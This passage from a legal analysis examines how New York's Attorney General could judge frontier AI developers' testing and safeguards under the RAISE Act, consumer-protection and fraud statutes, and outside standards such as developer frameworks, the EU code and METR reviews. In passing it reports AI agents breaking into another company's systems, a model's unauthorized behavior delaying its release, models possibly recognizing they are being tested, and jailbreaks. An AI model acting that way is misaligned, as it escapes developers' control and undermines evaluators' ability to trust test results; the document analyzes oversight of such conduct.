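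The other argument relies on the legislature's findings. In one, the legislature warns about models developed without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". In another, it says that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. "Due care" is a term from negligence law, and a court might use the finding to interpret an unclear provision. But the findings come before article 44-B and are not part of it, and this one describes what safety depends on without imposing a duty on anyone. In the same sentence, the legislature says it intends to create "more transparency".

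The text therefore does not prohibit an inadequate framework that is published, honest and followed. The Attorney General may still be able to examine adequacy if the developer promises a result in its framework. For example, if a developer writes that it will not release a dangerous model until its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, the office can ask whether they did, because failing to comply with the framework is one of the four breaches. Illuminate's contracts with school districts served a similar purpose.

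This gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because a commitment to "consider" further safeguards is much harder to break than a commitment to have them. A developer can also weaken an existing framework if it publishes the change and a justification within thirty days, and the Act does not require the justification to be good. The main restraint is publicity, since outsiders can compare the old version with the new.

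The Attorney General could also examine a safeguard under the ban on misleading statements. If a company's transparency report describes its protections against biological misuse as effective, but the company's own tests show that users easily get past them, the Attorney General would need to examine the tests to prove that the report was misleading. The office would then be judging the safeguard only against the company's description of it.

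### The safeguards duty that the legislature removed

The first version of the Act would have covered the developer with the easy questionnaire. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists a requirement to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" among the duties in the bill that passed in June 2025. An earlier print from the New York State Senate has the same requirement and also forbids a developer to deploy a model that would create such a risk. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* likewise summarizes the law that Hochul signed in December as prohibiting deployments that pose critical harm risks. The earlier print defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least a hundred people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by criminal acts that a model carries out largely on its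 own.

This was very close to the SHIELD Act's approach. The words "appropriate" and "unreasonable" had no fixed meaning, so the Attorney General could have interpreted them case by case. The duty also did not depend on an incident. A developer that published a poor protocol and followed it exactly could still have been in violation.

The rewrite also dropped some requirements that would have given an investigator evidence. Hunton says the June 2025 bill required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Developers had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years, and show the Attorney General the unredacted protocol on request. The final Act requires developers to publish summaries and to keep the redacted parts of any document for five years. The Attorney General can still subpoena a company's records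 but may find fewer of them. The earlier print allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, ten times the final amounts. It also let the Attorney General seek an injunction.

Courts are usually reluctant to read a duty back into a statute after the legislature has removed it. Here, lawmakers passed a safeguards duty, the governor asked for changes, and the final text dropped it, so it is difficult to argue that the remaining provisions implicitly require adequate safeguards.

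The deletion matters less for other laws. Under section 1424, the Act's duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" and do not limit existing rights or remedies. A developer therefore cannot defend itself under another statute simply by showing that it followed the RAISE Act.

California had already been through a similar change. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The state passed a transparency law the following year, and Davis Wright Tremaine observes that New York's rewrite largely aligned the RAISE Act with that law.

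### Private information, unfair practices and deception

Section 899-bb applies to AI developers as it does to other businesses. If attackers stole the names and passwords of a chatbot's users, the Attorney General could investigate the developer as the office investigated EyeMed. But the section protects only private information, so it does not cover other harms a model could cause, such as helping someone make a pathogen. It also would not normally cover the theft of a model's weights, unless the thieves also took personal data.

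Section 349 has been a better candidate since February 2026, when it was extended to cover unfair and abusive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This is nearly the test the court applied in *Wyndham*. It also resembles the Hand formula, so it would let the Attorney General explicitly weigh injury against benefits, which § 899-bb does not. The ban on abusive practices is less relevant to safeguards because it mainly concerns companies that exploit people's confusion or weak position.

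Suppose a developer knows that a simple way of phrasing requests gets its model to help with phishing, and that a cheap filter could block most such requests, but it releases the model without the filter. Recipients of the phishing emails may suffer substantial losses, and they have no say in how the developer protects its model. The developer would point to the model's enormous benefits, but the Attorney General could reply that only the benefits of omitting the filter count. *Wyndham* supports this reply because the court did not weigh the harm from weak security against the value of having hotels.

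A rare catastrophe is harder to fit into the test. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to mass deaths, many people would want much stronger safeguards, but it would be odd to call the deaths "likely". The FTC argued in the LabMD case that a low probability of very serious harm could be enough. In a 2016 order that put the agency's decision on hold, the Eleventh Circuit doubted that "likely" could cover something with a low likelihood. New York's courts need not agree, but the objection would be strongest for the risks the RAISE Act addresses.

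Section 349 also still covers deception. Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) shows how specific a statement about security may have to be to count as deceptive. The Attorney General had sued Citibank over scammers who took money from customers' accounts. Oetken dismissed the claims based on the bank's general commitment to security because he considered that commitment "puffery", or vague praise that no reasonable customer would rely on. He allowed claims that the bank had told particular customers their accounts were secure while scammers were attacking them. The Attorney General did not have to show that anyone had suffered an injury.

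The ruling casts some doubt on the deception finding against Wegmans. The "top priority" language in its privacy policy is much like the statements Oetken rejected, although other parts of the policy were more definite. An AI company's declaration that it cares deeply about safety would probably be puffery too, but a statement that outside experts tested a named model and found no serious risk would not be. The RAISE Act will require large developers to publish far more such specific statements.

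### Executive Law § 63(12) and the Zelle case

Section 63(12) lets the Attorney General act against repeated illegality or repeated fraud. To prove illegality, the office must show that the company broke some other law. Oetken notes that courts have accepted a violation of any state or federal law or regulation, so repeated breaches of the RAISE Act would presumably count. The Attorney General could then ask for an injunction, which § 1427 does not mention. Section 1424 preserves existing remedies, which counts against any argument by a developer that the legislature intended the RAISE Act's penalties to be the only ones. The illegality ground does not cover a weak framework that breaks no other law.

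Fraud has a broad meaning under § 63(12). According to a 2021 appeals court decision summarized by the New York Appellate Digest (2021), the test is whether conduct tends to deceive or "creates an atmosphere conducive to fraud". Under the second part of that test, the Attorney General can try to hold a company responsible for a system that makes it easy for other people to commit fraud.

The Zelle lawsuit depends partly on that theory. Zelle is an instant payment network operated by Early Warning Services (EWS), which seven large banks own. Attorney General Letitia James sued EWS in August 2025. Consumer Finance Monitor (2025) quotes two of her allegations. The first is that EWS created such an atmosphere by building a network it knew was highly susceptible to fraud and failing to take "basic, known, effective measures" against the fraud. The second is that EWS marketed the network as safe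 when it was not.

*NY Zelle Suit Highlights Fraud Risks Of Electronic Payments* (Ofak, Katz and Calabresi, 2025) describes the alleged weaknesses. Users could register with an email address or phone number and a bank account, without further verification. Banks had to show only the recipient's first name. If a victim reported one email address as fraudulent, the scammer could keep using others linked to the same bank account. For several years EWS let people register addresses that seemed to belong to a bank or a government agency. It also removed modest protections it had introduced in 2019.

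James relies on much the same evidence as in the data security settlements. Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG’s Suit Over ‘Rampant’ Fraud* (2026) reports her claims that EWS adopted basic safeguards only in 2023, four years after proposing them, and that consumers lost more than $1 billion to fraud between 2019 and 2022. America’s Credit Unions' *New York AG sues Zelle operator over alleged fraud protection failures* reports that the complaint also alleges the 2023 measures sharply reduced losses. If these allegations are true, they are better evidence than most repairs made after a breach, because they show that the safeguards worked and that EWS had thought of them years earlier.

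EWS asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its advertising was not misleading and that § 63(12) does not make a company liable for other people's fraud or for "passive nonfeasance" (a mere failure to act). ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging N.Y. Supreme Court to dismiss Zelle lawsuit* (2026) summarizes a brief that a banking association filed in support of EWS. According to the brief, 99.98% of Zelle payments involve no report of fraud, and the "antifraud measures" that James wants the court to order are vague. Losses could still be very large, because 0.02% of the payments on a big network can add up to a great deal of money. The vagueness objection is stronger, and the FTC's order in *LabMD* failed for a similar reason.

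On 20 July 2026, Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond allowed nearly all of the case to proceed. She found that James had sufficiently alleged that EWS "prioritized accessibility, convenience, consumer adoption, and market dominance at the expense of consumer safety". EWS had also conceded that it keeps fees from fraudulent payments, which raised the question of whether it had approved of them. She rejected the argument that EWS merely runs a network. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the complaint described misconduct by EWS itself in how it designed, operated, monitored and marketed Zelle.

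At this stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so she decided only that they could support a claim if proved. She did not find that Zelle's safeguards were inadequate or say which ones the law required. EWS plans to appeal. Ofak and colleagues point out that even if the case goes to trial, a court could find that the company did not know enough for its conduct to count as fraud. Consumer Finance Monitor also lists claims under §§ 349 and 350, but its own earlier report and America's Credit Unions both say the complaint has a single count under § 63(12). The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat an unfairness claim under the amended § 349.

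The closest AI parallel would be a developer whose model helps scammers impersonate banks or relatives. If the developer had known about this for years, shelved a workable safeguard and advertised the product as safe, the Attorney General could make nearly the same allegations as in the Zelle case. The developer might be in a weaker position than EWS. The banks say that scammers persuade their victims through calls, texts and social media that EWS cannot see, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers processes the scammer's requests itself.

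The theory would be hard to apply to weapons or to a model that escapes its developer's control, because it covers an atmosphere conducive to fraud, not to harm in general, and those dangers do not depend on deceiving anyone. The Attorney General could still use the fraud provision if a developer lied about those dangers.

### Rules from the Department of Financial Services

The new DFS office can fill some of the gaps in the RAISE Act by regulation. Its enforcement powers are narrow, although the Senate sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes it as an office to enforce the law and issue rules. Large frontier developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. The Attorney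 General brings the cases about frameworks, false statements and incidents.

The power to make rules is wider. Section 1429 lets the office adopt regulations to implement the Act "as needed" and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Its examples, which all concern disclosure, are information about what happened after an incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and the delivery of frameworks to the office.

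A regulation that set a minimum level of protection would be open to challenge. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's indoor smoking rules because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could make the same argument against a safeguards rule and add that the legislature had considered such a duty and removed it. DFS requires specific protections, such as multi-factor authentication, in its cybersecurity regulation, but it issued that regulation under other powers.

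The office could probably achieve a good deal through disclosure rules alone. It might require each framework to state what evidence the developer needs before it judges its mitigations adequate. The developer could still choose its own standard, but once that standard was in the framework, the developer would have to comply with it and the Attorney General could penalize a failure. The rule would also make it harder to hide a low standard behind general language.

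### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. President Donald Trump issued an executive order to limit state regulation of AI little more than a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). In the order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law that overrides the RAISE Act.

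If Congress did act, the effect would depend on the wording. In the Citibank case, a federal preemption clause defeated a claim under § 899-bb. The Attorney General had accused the bank of failing to train its employees and to detect suspicious activity in customers' accounts. A federal regulation, the Red Flags Rule, already required banks to train their staff and have reasonable policies for detecting and responding to identity theft. The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars states from imposing requirements "with respect to the conduct required by" the provisions that rule implements. Oetken found that the state's claim concerned exactly the same conduct and dismissed it without deciding whether Citibank's safeguards were reasonable.

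He stressed that federal law would leave the SHIELD Act in force in some cases, such as one unrelated to identity theft. But he refused to let the Attorney General enforce the federal rule through § 63(12), because Congress had reserved enforcement for federal officials. A federal AI law with similar clauses could therefore block claims under New York's general statutes as well as the RAISE Act, at least where those claims concerned the same testing or safeguards.

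Under the RAISE Act, the DFS office may designate a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents if it is at least roughly as strict as New York's. A developer that follows the federal standard counts as complying with the state's reporting duty, and one that chooses it but fails to meet it violates the Act. This provision resembles the "deemed compliant" provision of § 899-bb but is much narrower, since it does not cover the framework, the transparency reports or the ban on false statements.

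## What a developer's testing and safeguards could be compared with

To claim that an AI developer's safeguards were inadequate, the Attorney General needs something to compare them with, whichever New York law the office uses. In the data security cases, the office could use EyeMed's own virtual private network, the payment card rules, NIST's rating of a flaw, and the office's own two guides. Fewer such comparisons exist for frontier AI. Those that do exist work fairly well for judging the security of a developer's computers, but poorly for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

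### The statute's examples applied to AI development

Most of the examples in § 899-bb have a counterpart at a company that trains frontier models. In the table, a match is close if an investigator could judge the AI version in much the same way as the original, and loose if only the wording carries over.

| Safeguard in § 899-bb | Counterpart at an AI developer | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible person | An officer or committee that reviews test results and advises on releases | Close |
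| Identify foreseeable risks | Work out how a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or evade control | Partial: some of the risks have never occurred |
| Assess whether safeguards are sufficient | Decide before release whether the mitigations reduce the risk enough | Loose: no agreed measure of "enough" |
| Train and manage staff | Security training; limits on who can copy a model or start a training run | Close |
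| Choose capable suppliers and bind them by contract | Vet cloud hosts, data contractors and outside testers | Close for cloud hosts, partial for the others |
| Adjust to changed circumstances | Retest after further training; tighten controls after an incident | Close |
| Detect, prevent and respond to attacks or failures | Protect model weights; keep an incident response plan | Close |
| Test and monitor key controls | Check that filters, monitoring and isolation work | Close for faults, partial for overall strength |
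| No direct equivalent | Dangerous-capability tests | Loose |
| No direct equivalent | Resistance to misuse by the model's own users | Loose |

Model weights are the easiest case because protecting them is much like protecting a customer database, which thieves also want and some employees also need to use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a document OpenAI wrote to meet new legal requirements calls for encrypting unreleased weights, multi-factor authentication, and approval by more than one person for sensitive actions. The document also follows ISO 27001 and SOC 2, security standards that many ordinary businesses use. The Attorney General has already faulted companies in other industries for lacking encryption or multi-factor authentication. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization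 RAND, offers more demanding guidance. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security for progressively more capable attackers. An investigator could therefore ask whether a developer had encrypted the files and which attackers it had planned for.

Incident response also carries over well, even when the incident was caused by a model and not by an intruder. The company still has to contain the problem, find out who was affected and fix the cause. OpenAI adjusted its program to new circumstances after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. It paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August under stricter requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

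Testing of controls is a close match when the question is whether a control was running. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap affected the company's risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. An investigator could ask why without a theory of AI safety. The same question arose at Wegmans, which left a storage container open for 39 months.

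Dangerous-capability tests are different because they examine the product itself, not the protection around it. A model may fail to give useful help with a weapon because it lacks the knowledge, or because the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. The model may also recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. The data security cases don't help with this problem, because a login page works the same way whether or not an auditor is watching.

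Misuse is also awkward because the attacker is often a customer with a valid account. A developer cannot simply lock attackers out, since a chemistry student and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more resistant than its predecessor to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The company bases this on its own tests and on a program of internal and external attacks. The comparison is good evidence of improvement, but it does not establish that the remaining weaknesses are acceptable, and § 899-bb gives an investigator no way to decide how many successful jailbreaks are too many.

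### Five candidate standards

An investigator would have to look outside the statute for a standard. The five available candidates differ a good deal in how precise they are, how many companies follow them, and how much evidence there is that following them makes a model safe.

| Candidate | Specific? | Widely adopted? | Well evidenced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own framework | Often on procedure, less on acceptable risk | Binds one company | Depends on the company's own tests |
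| Rivals' frameworks | Shared headings, different thresholds | Most leading developers have one | Good evidence of what is feasible |
| EU code of practice | Detailed on procedure and reporting | Most leading Western developers signed, with exceptions | Expert drafting, little enforcement so far |
| US government and industry guidance | General, except on security | Voluntary, with uneven use | Strong on security, thin on model behavior |
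| Outside review | Specific to one company and its models | Still rare in depth | Best evidence on adequacy, limited by access |

#### The developer's own framework

A developer's own framework is the natural first comparison because the Attorney General can enforce it under the RAISE Act. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. An investigator could find out from the records what the group recommended and whether the leaders overruled it. It would be harder to judge whether the risks were sufficiently minimized, because the framework leaves "sufficiently" about as open as § 899-bb leaves "reasonable".

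In September 2026 OpenAI used its own standards to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company needed to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the model. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

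This would be useful evidence in a case about a later model because it shows that OpenAI can measure unauthorized behavior well enough to act on the results, and that it can bear the cost of skipping a release. If the company released another model with similar results, the Attorney General could ask what had changed, much as the office asked why EyeMed protected one system better than another. But the bar appears to be internal, so the public cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether the bar was high enough. And if a rival had no such bar, the Attorney General could not judge it against its own standard.

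Developers also change their standards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. Anthropic's August 2026 report also sets out new thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it, since that is when the company learns whether the threshold makes sense, but it also has a commercial reason. An investigator would want the old and new versions and the internal discussion about the change.

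Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's main safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right. Flexibility is valuable when the science is changing quickly, but a standard is a poor measure of reasonable care if the company can relax it when it becomes inconvenient.

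Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "compliance" framework with no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU code. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

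The distinction could matter a great deal in New York because the RAISE Act penalizes a company for departing from the framework it publishes under the Act, which is likely to be the compliance document. A stricter promise that appears only in the other policy might not be enforceable under the Act. The Attorney General could still treat it as a misleading public statement, as the office did with Illuminate's privacy pledge.

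#### Rivals' frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, has compared the published policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds nine shared elements, including plans to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the mitigations are ready, to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities, and to schedule the tests. It adds that each policy takes a distinct approach to risk.

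Based on the shared elements, the Attorney General could say with some confidence that a large developer with no plan for when to test its models was out of line with its industry. The office could not say the same of a particular threshold for biological risk, because the industry has no common threshold.

Rivals' practices are most useful as evidence of what a company can afford. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, a substantial burden. This is one of the few public figures for what an AI safeguard costs. A competitor could fairly argue that its own models did not need such monitoring, but would have trouble arguing that no company could afford it.

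A standard based on what rivals do can also fall. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. If every developer reserved the same right, the least careful one could lower the customary standard for all of them.

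#### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, is more specific than any American document of similar standing. Developers that sign it must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must ordinarily use independent outside evaluators, and they must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

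OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the code. Meta refused when it came out, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Enough developers signed to make the code a serious candidate for an industry standard. The code also gives the Attorney General an argument that worked against EyeMed, because a developer that takes a precaution for its European users can hardly call it impractical for New Yorkers.

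The code sets no limit on acceptable risk. Each developer defines and justifies its own criteria for accepting a risk. There is also little experience of enforcement, because the Commission's power to fine developers of these models was not due to begin until August 2026. A New York court could treat the code as evidence of good procedure, but signing it would not prove that a model was safe. The Attorney General has no authority to enforce European law as such.

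#### American and British guidance

NIST is the obvious American source, and its severity rating helped to show what Filters Fast should have done. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and general, and applies to any organization that uses AI. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a guide that NIST issued in a second draft in January 2025, is much closer to the subject. It covers predicting misuse, preventing theft of the model, measuring the risk and deciding whether to deploy. A draft is weaker evidence than a finished standard, but a developer that had read this one could hardly claim to be unaware of its main points.

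The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, publishes technical guidance on testing and safeguards. This guidance can help show what leading developers consider feasible, but it is less persuasive on what they owe the public because those developers write it.

In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to mitigations at each one, and being prepared to pause if the mitigations are not in place. It is too old and too general to use for judging a model released in 2026, but it makes it hard for a developer to argue that nobody had thought of setting thresholds in advance.

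None of this guidance resembles the Attorney General's advice on credential stuffing, which drew on real attacks and on defenses that had worked. No regulator has a comparable record of failures and successes in frontier AI to draw on.

#### Outside review

An independent reviewer can assess whether a particular company's evidence supports its conclusion about a particular model, which the other candidates for comparison mostly do not address. METR did this in October 2026 for Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

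Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Material missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

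The review recognizes that a company can reach a conclusion that is probably right by an inadequate method, a distinction an investigator might easily miss. A low risk would justify fairly thin safeguards on a pure cost-benefit test, but the examples in § 899-bb suggest otherwise, because they treat assessing whether safeguards are sufficient as a safeguard in its own right. The low estimate is also likely to become outdated. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the next model may need protections that this one does not, and a method that cannot detect the change would be a serious weakness.

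Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The company announced a more open arrangement that month. It gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

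METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers. This concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's word. The Attorney General could subpoena the evidence, so an outside review would be more useful to an investigator than to the public.

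METR and Anthropic have disagreed about other conclusions too. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a written threshold, the Attorney General would have a hard time proving from the text alone that it had.

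Outside review is spreading slowly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Taking part in a pilot is not the same as giving reviewers regular access before each release. A developer would now look unusual if it refused all outside review, but not if it allowed only a narrow review.

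### Whether custom can define reasonable care so early

The main objection to all five candidates is that the industry is too young to have an established custom. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer. Companies also do not make standardized claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety.

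The AI industry is still proposing to agree on a shared safety test, so it has no established custom of passing one. OpenAI recently called for shared rules under which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before training more capable models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) observes that the proposal leaves open both the exact threshold and how a developer would pass the first check.

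But New York's courts have judged young technologies before. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wooden wheel on a new car collapsed and injured the driver. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and not inspected it. The state's highest court held that a carmaker owed a duty of care to people who had not bought the car from it directly, and that buying from a reputable supplier did not excuse it from inspecting. The car industry was barely twenty years old, but the court did not need to wait for carmakers to agree on a standard for wheels, because an ordinary inspection could have revealed the defect.

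Learned Hand went further in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal case about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, and few other tug companies supplied them. Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Radios were cheap and plainly worked. The case is a good answer to a developer that leaves its weights unencrypted because its competitors do, but it helps little with how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, since there may be no effective method available to adopt.

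New York courts now treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was badly cut when an ordinary glass shower door broke, and he showed that landlords had commonly been using safety glass for years. The state's highest court held that a custom need not be universal to count as evidence, but it must be reasonable and "fairly well defined", so that people in the business can be expected to know it. Encrypting model weights and testing a model before release probably meet that description already, but no particular pass mark for biological risk does.

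Legal scholars disagree about how far ordinary negligence law can apply to AI developers. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), conclude that developers already face considerable exposure under existing law. They warn that a developer may substantially increase that exposure by not following industry-leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and robust safeguards against misuse. On that view, a developer's testing and safeguards are best compared with those of the best developers, not the average one. They also acknowledge that how courts will treat these claims is very uncertain.

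Bryan Choi gives more weight to the lack of consensus in *AI Malpractice* (2024). In medicine and law, courts usually judge professionals by customary practice, which allows a range of methods above a minimum level of competence. Choi thinks courts could eventually apply this standard to the parts of AI development where experts legitimately differ, and ordinary reasonable care to the parts where they agree. For now, though, he favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts would then have no need to compare the developer's safeguards with anything, but none of the New York statutes discussed here lets the Attorney General sue on that basis.

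Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a deeper problem. A negligence case usually depends on a specific precaution that the defendant failed to take. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, the injured person may be unable to name one, and a court may never examine the decision to build or release the model. Weil also proposes strict liability, along with punitive damages for catastrophes so large that no developer could pay for them afterwards. His argument applies equally to a comparison with rivals' frameworks, because that comparison cannot reveal a danger that all the rivals accept.

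Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argued in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that judging people by custom discourages new methods, because anyone who departs from the usual practice takes on extra legal risk. A developer that replaced a standard filter with new and better monitoring could face more legal risk than one that kept the filter. An investigator can reduce this problem by accepting an equivalent measure, as the Illuminate settlement does for managing access keys.

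The objection that custom is too new is therefore weak for securing model weights, keeping filters switched on, and acting on one's own test results, but strong for setting the level of risk at which a developer must stop, which is where people most want a standard.

### EyeMed under an open standard and a detailed rule

One alternative to arguing about reasonableness is to write specific rules. The EyeMed breach allows a rare comparison of the two approaches, because the company paid two New York regulators over the same compromised mailbox (Alston & Bird, 2022). The Attorney General collected $600,000 under the open standard of § 899-bb, and the Department of Financial Services collected $4.5 million under its more specific cybersecurity regulation.

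The difference in method is clearest for multi-factor authentication. The Attorney General had to explain why the mailbox needed it, while the Department had to show little more than that EyeMed had missed a deadline. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *In the Matter of EyeMed Vision Care LLC*, the regulation had required multi-factor authentication for outside access to a company's internal network since 1 March 2018. EyeMed moved its email to Office 365 that December, did not begin adding the protection until March 2020, and finished on 18 September 2020. The intruder logged in nearly 28 months after the requirement took effect.

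The rule also allowed EyeMed to use an equally secure alternative if its chief information security officer approved it in writing, but nobody had approved one. A developer of a new kind of safeguard could work under a rule like this, because it requires a specific result and a signature but not a particular technology.

The rest of the order depended much more on judgment. The New York State Department of Financial Services found violations of seven sections of the regulation, three of them based on its conclusion that EyeMed had never carried out an adequate risk assessment. Outside vendors had audited EyeMed's IT controls and reviewed its general business risks, but the Department decided that this work did not count because none of it had looked at the personal information in the mailbox. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that commissioned a thorough outside review of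 cyberattack risks and then relied on it to defend its protections against biological misuse.

The two regulators also found different failings. The Department faulted EyeMed because nine employees shared one login to the mailbox, which is not among the four areas the Attorney General listed. The Attorney General faulted the short logs, which are not among the Department's seven violations. Detailed rules made some failings easier to prove but did not produce a complete account of what went wrong.

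Specific rules also gave the Department a claim over EyeMed's certifications. Companies had to certify their compliance each year, and EyeMed had done so for 2017 through 2020. The order calls all four certifications improper, even though EyeMed maintained that it had made them in good faith. The RAISE Act is more lenient because it makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

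The Department licenses EyeMed to sell insurance in New York, which gives it leverage that the Attorney General lacks. Its penalty against EyeMed was seven and a half times as large as the Attorney General's, but that difference may not be due to its detailed rules alone. In the 2025 settlements with eight car insurers, the Department collected only about a third more than the Attorney General.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that specific rules are more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. A rule is harder to write because someone has to work out the answer in advance, while an open standard is harder to apply because companies and courts have to work it out each time. By this reasoning, a specific rule makes more sense for securing remote email logins, which thousands of companies allow, than for testing frontier models. Only a handful of companies train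 those models, and each new one may raise risks that the last one did not.

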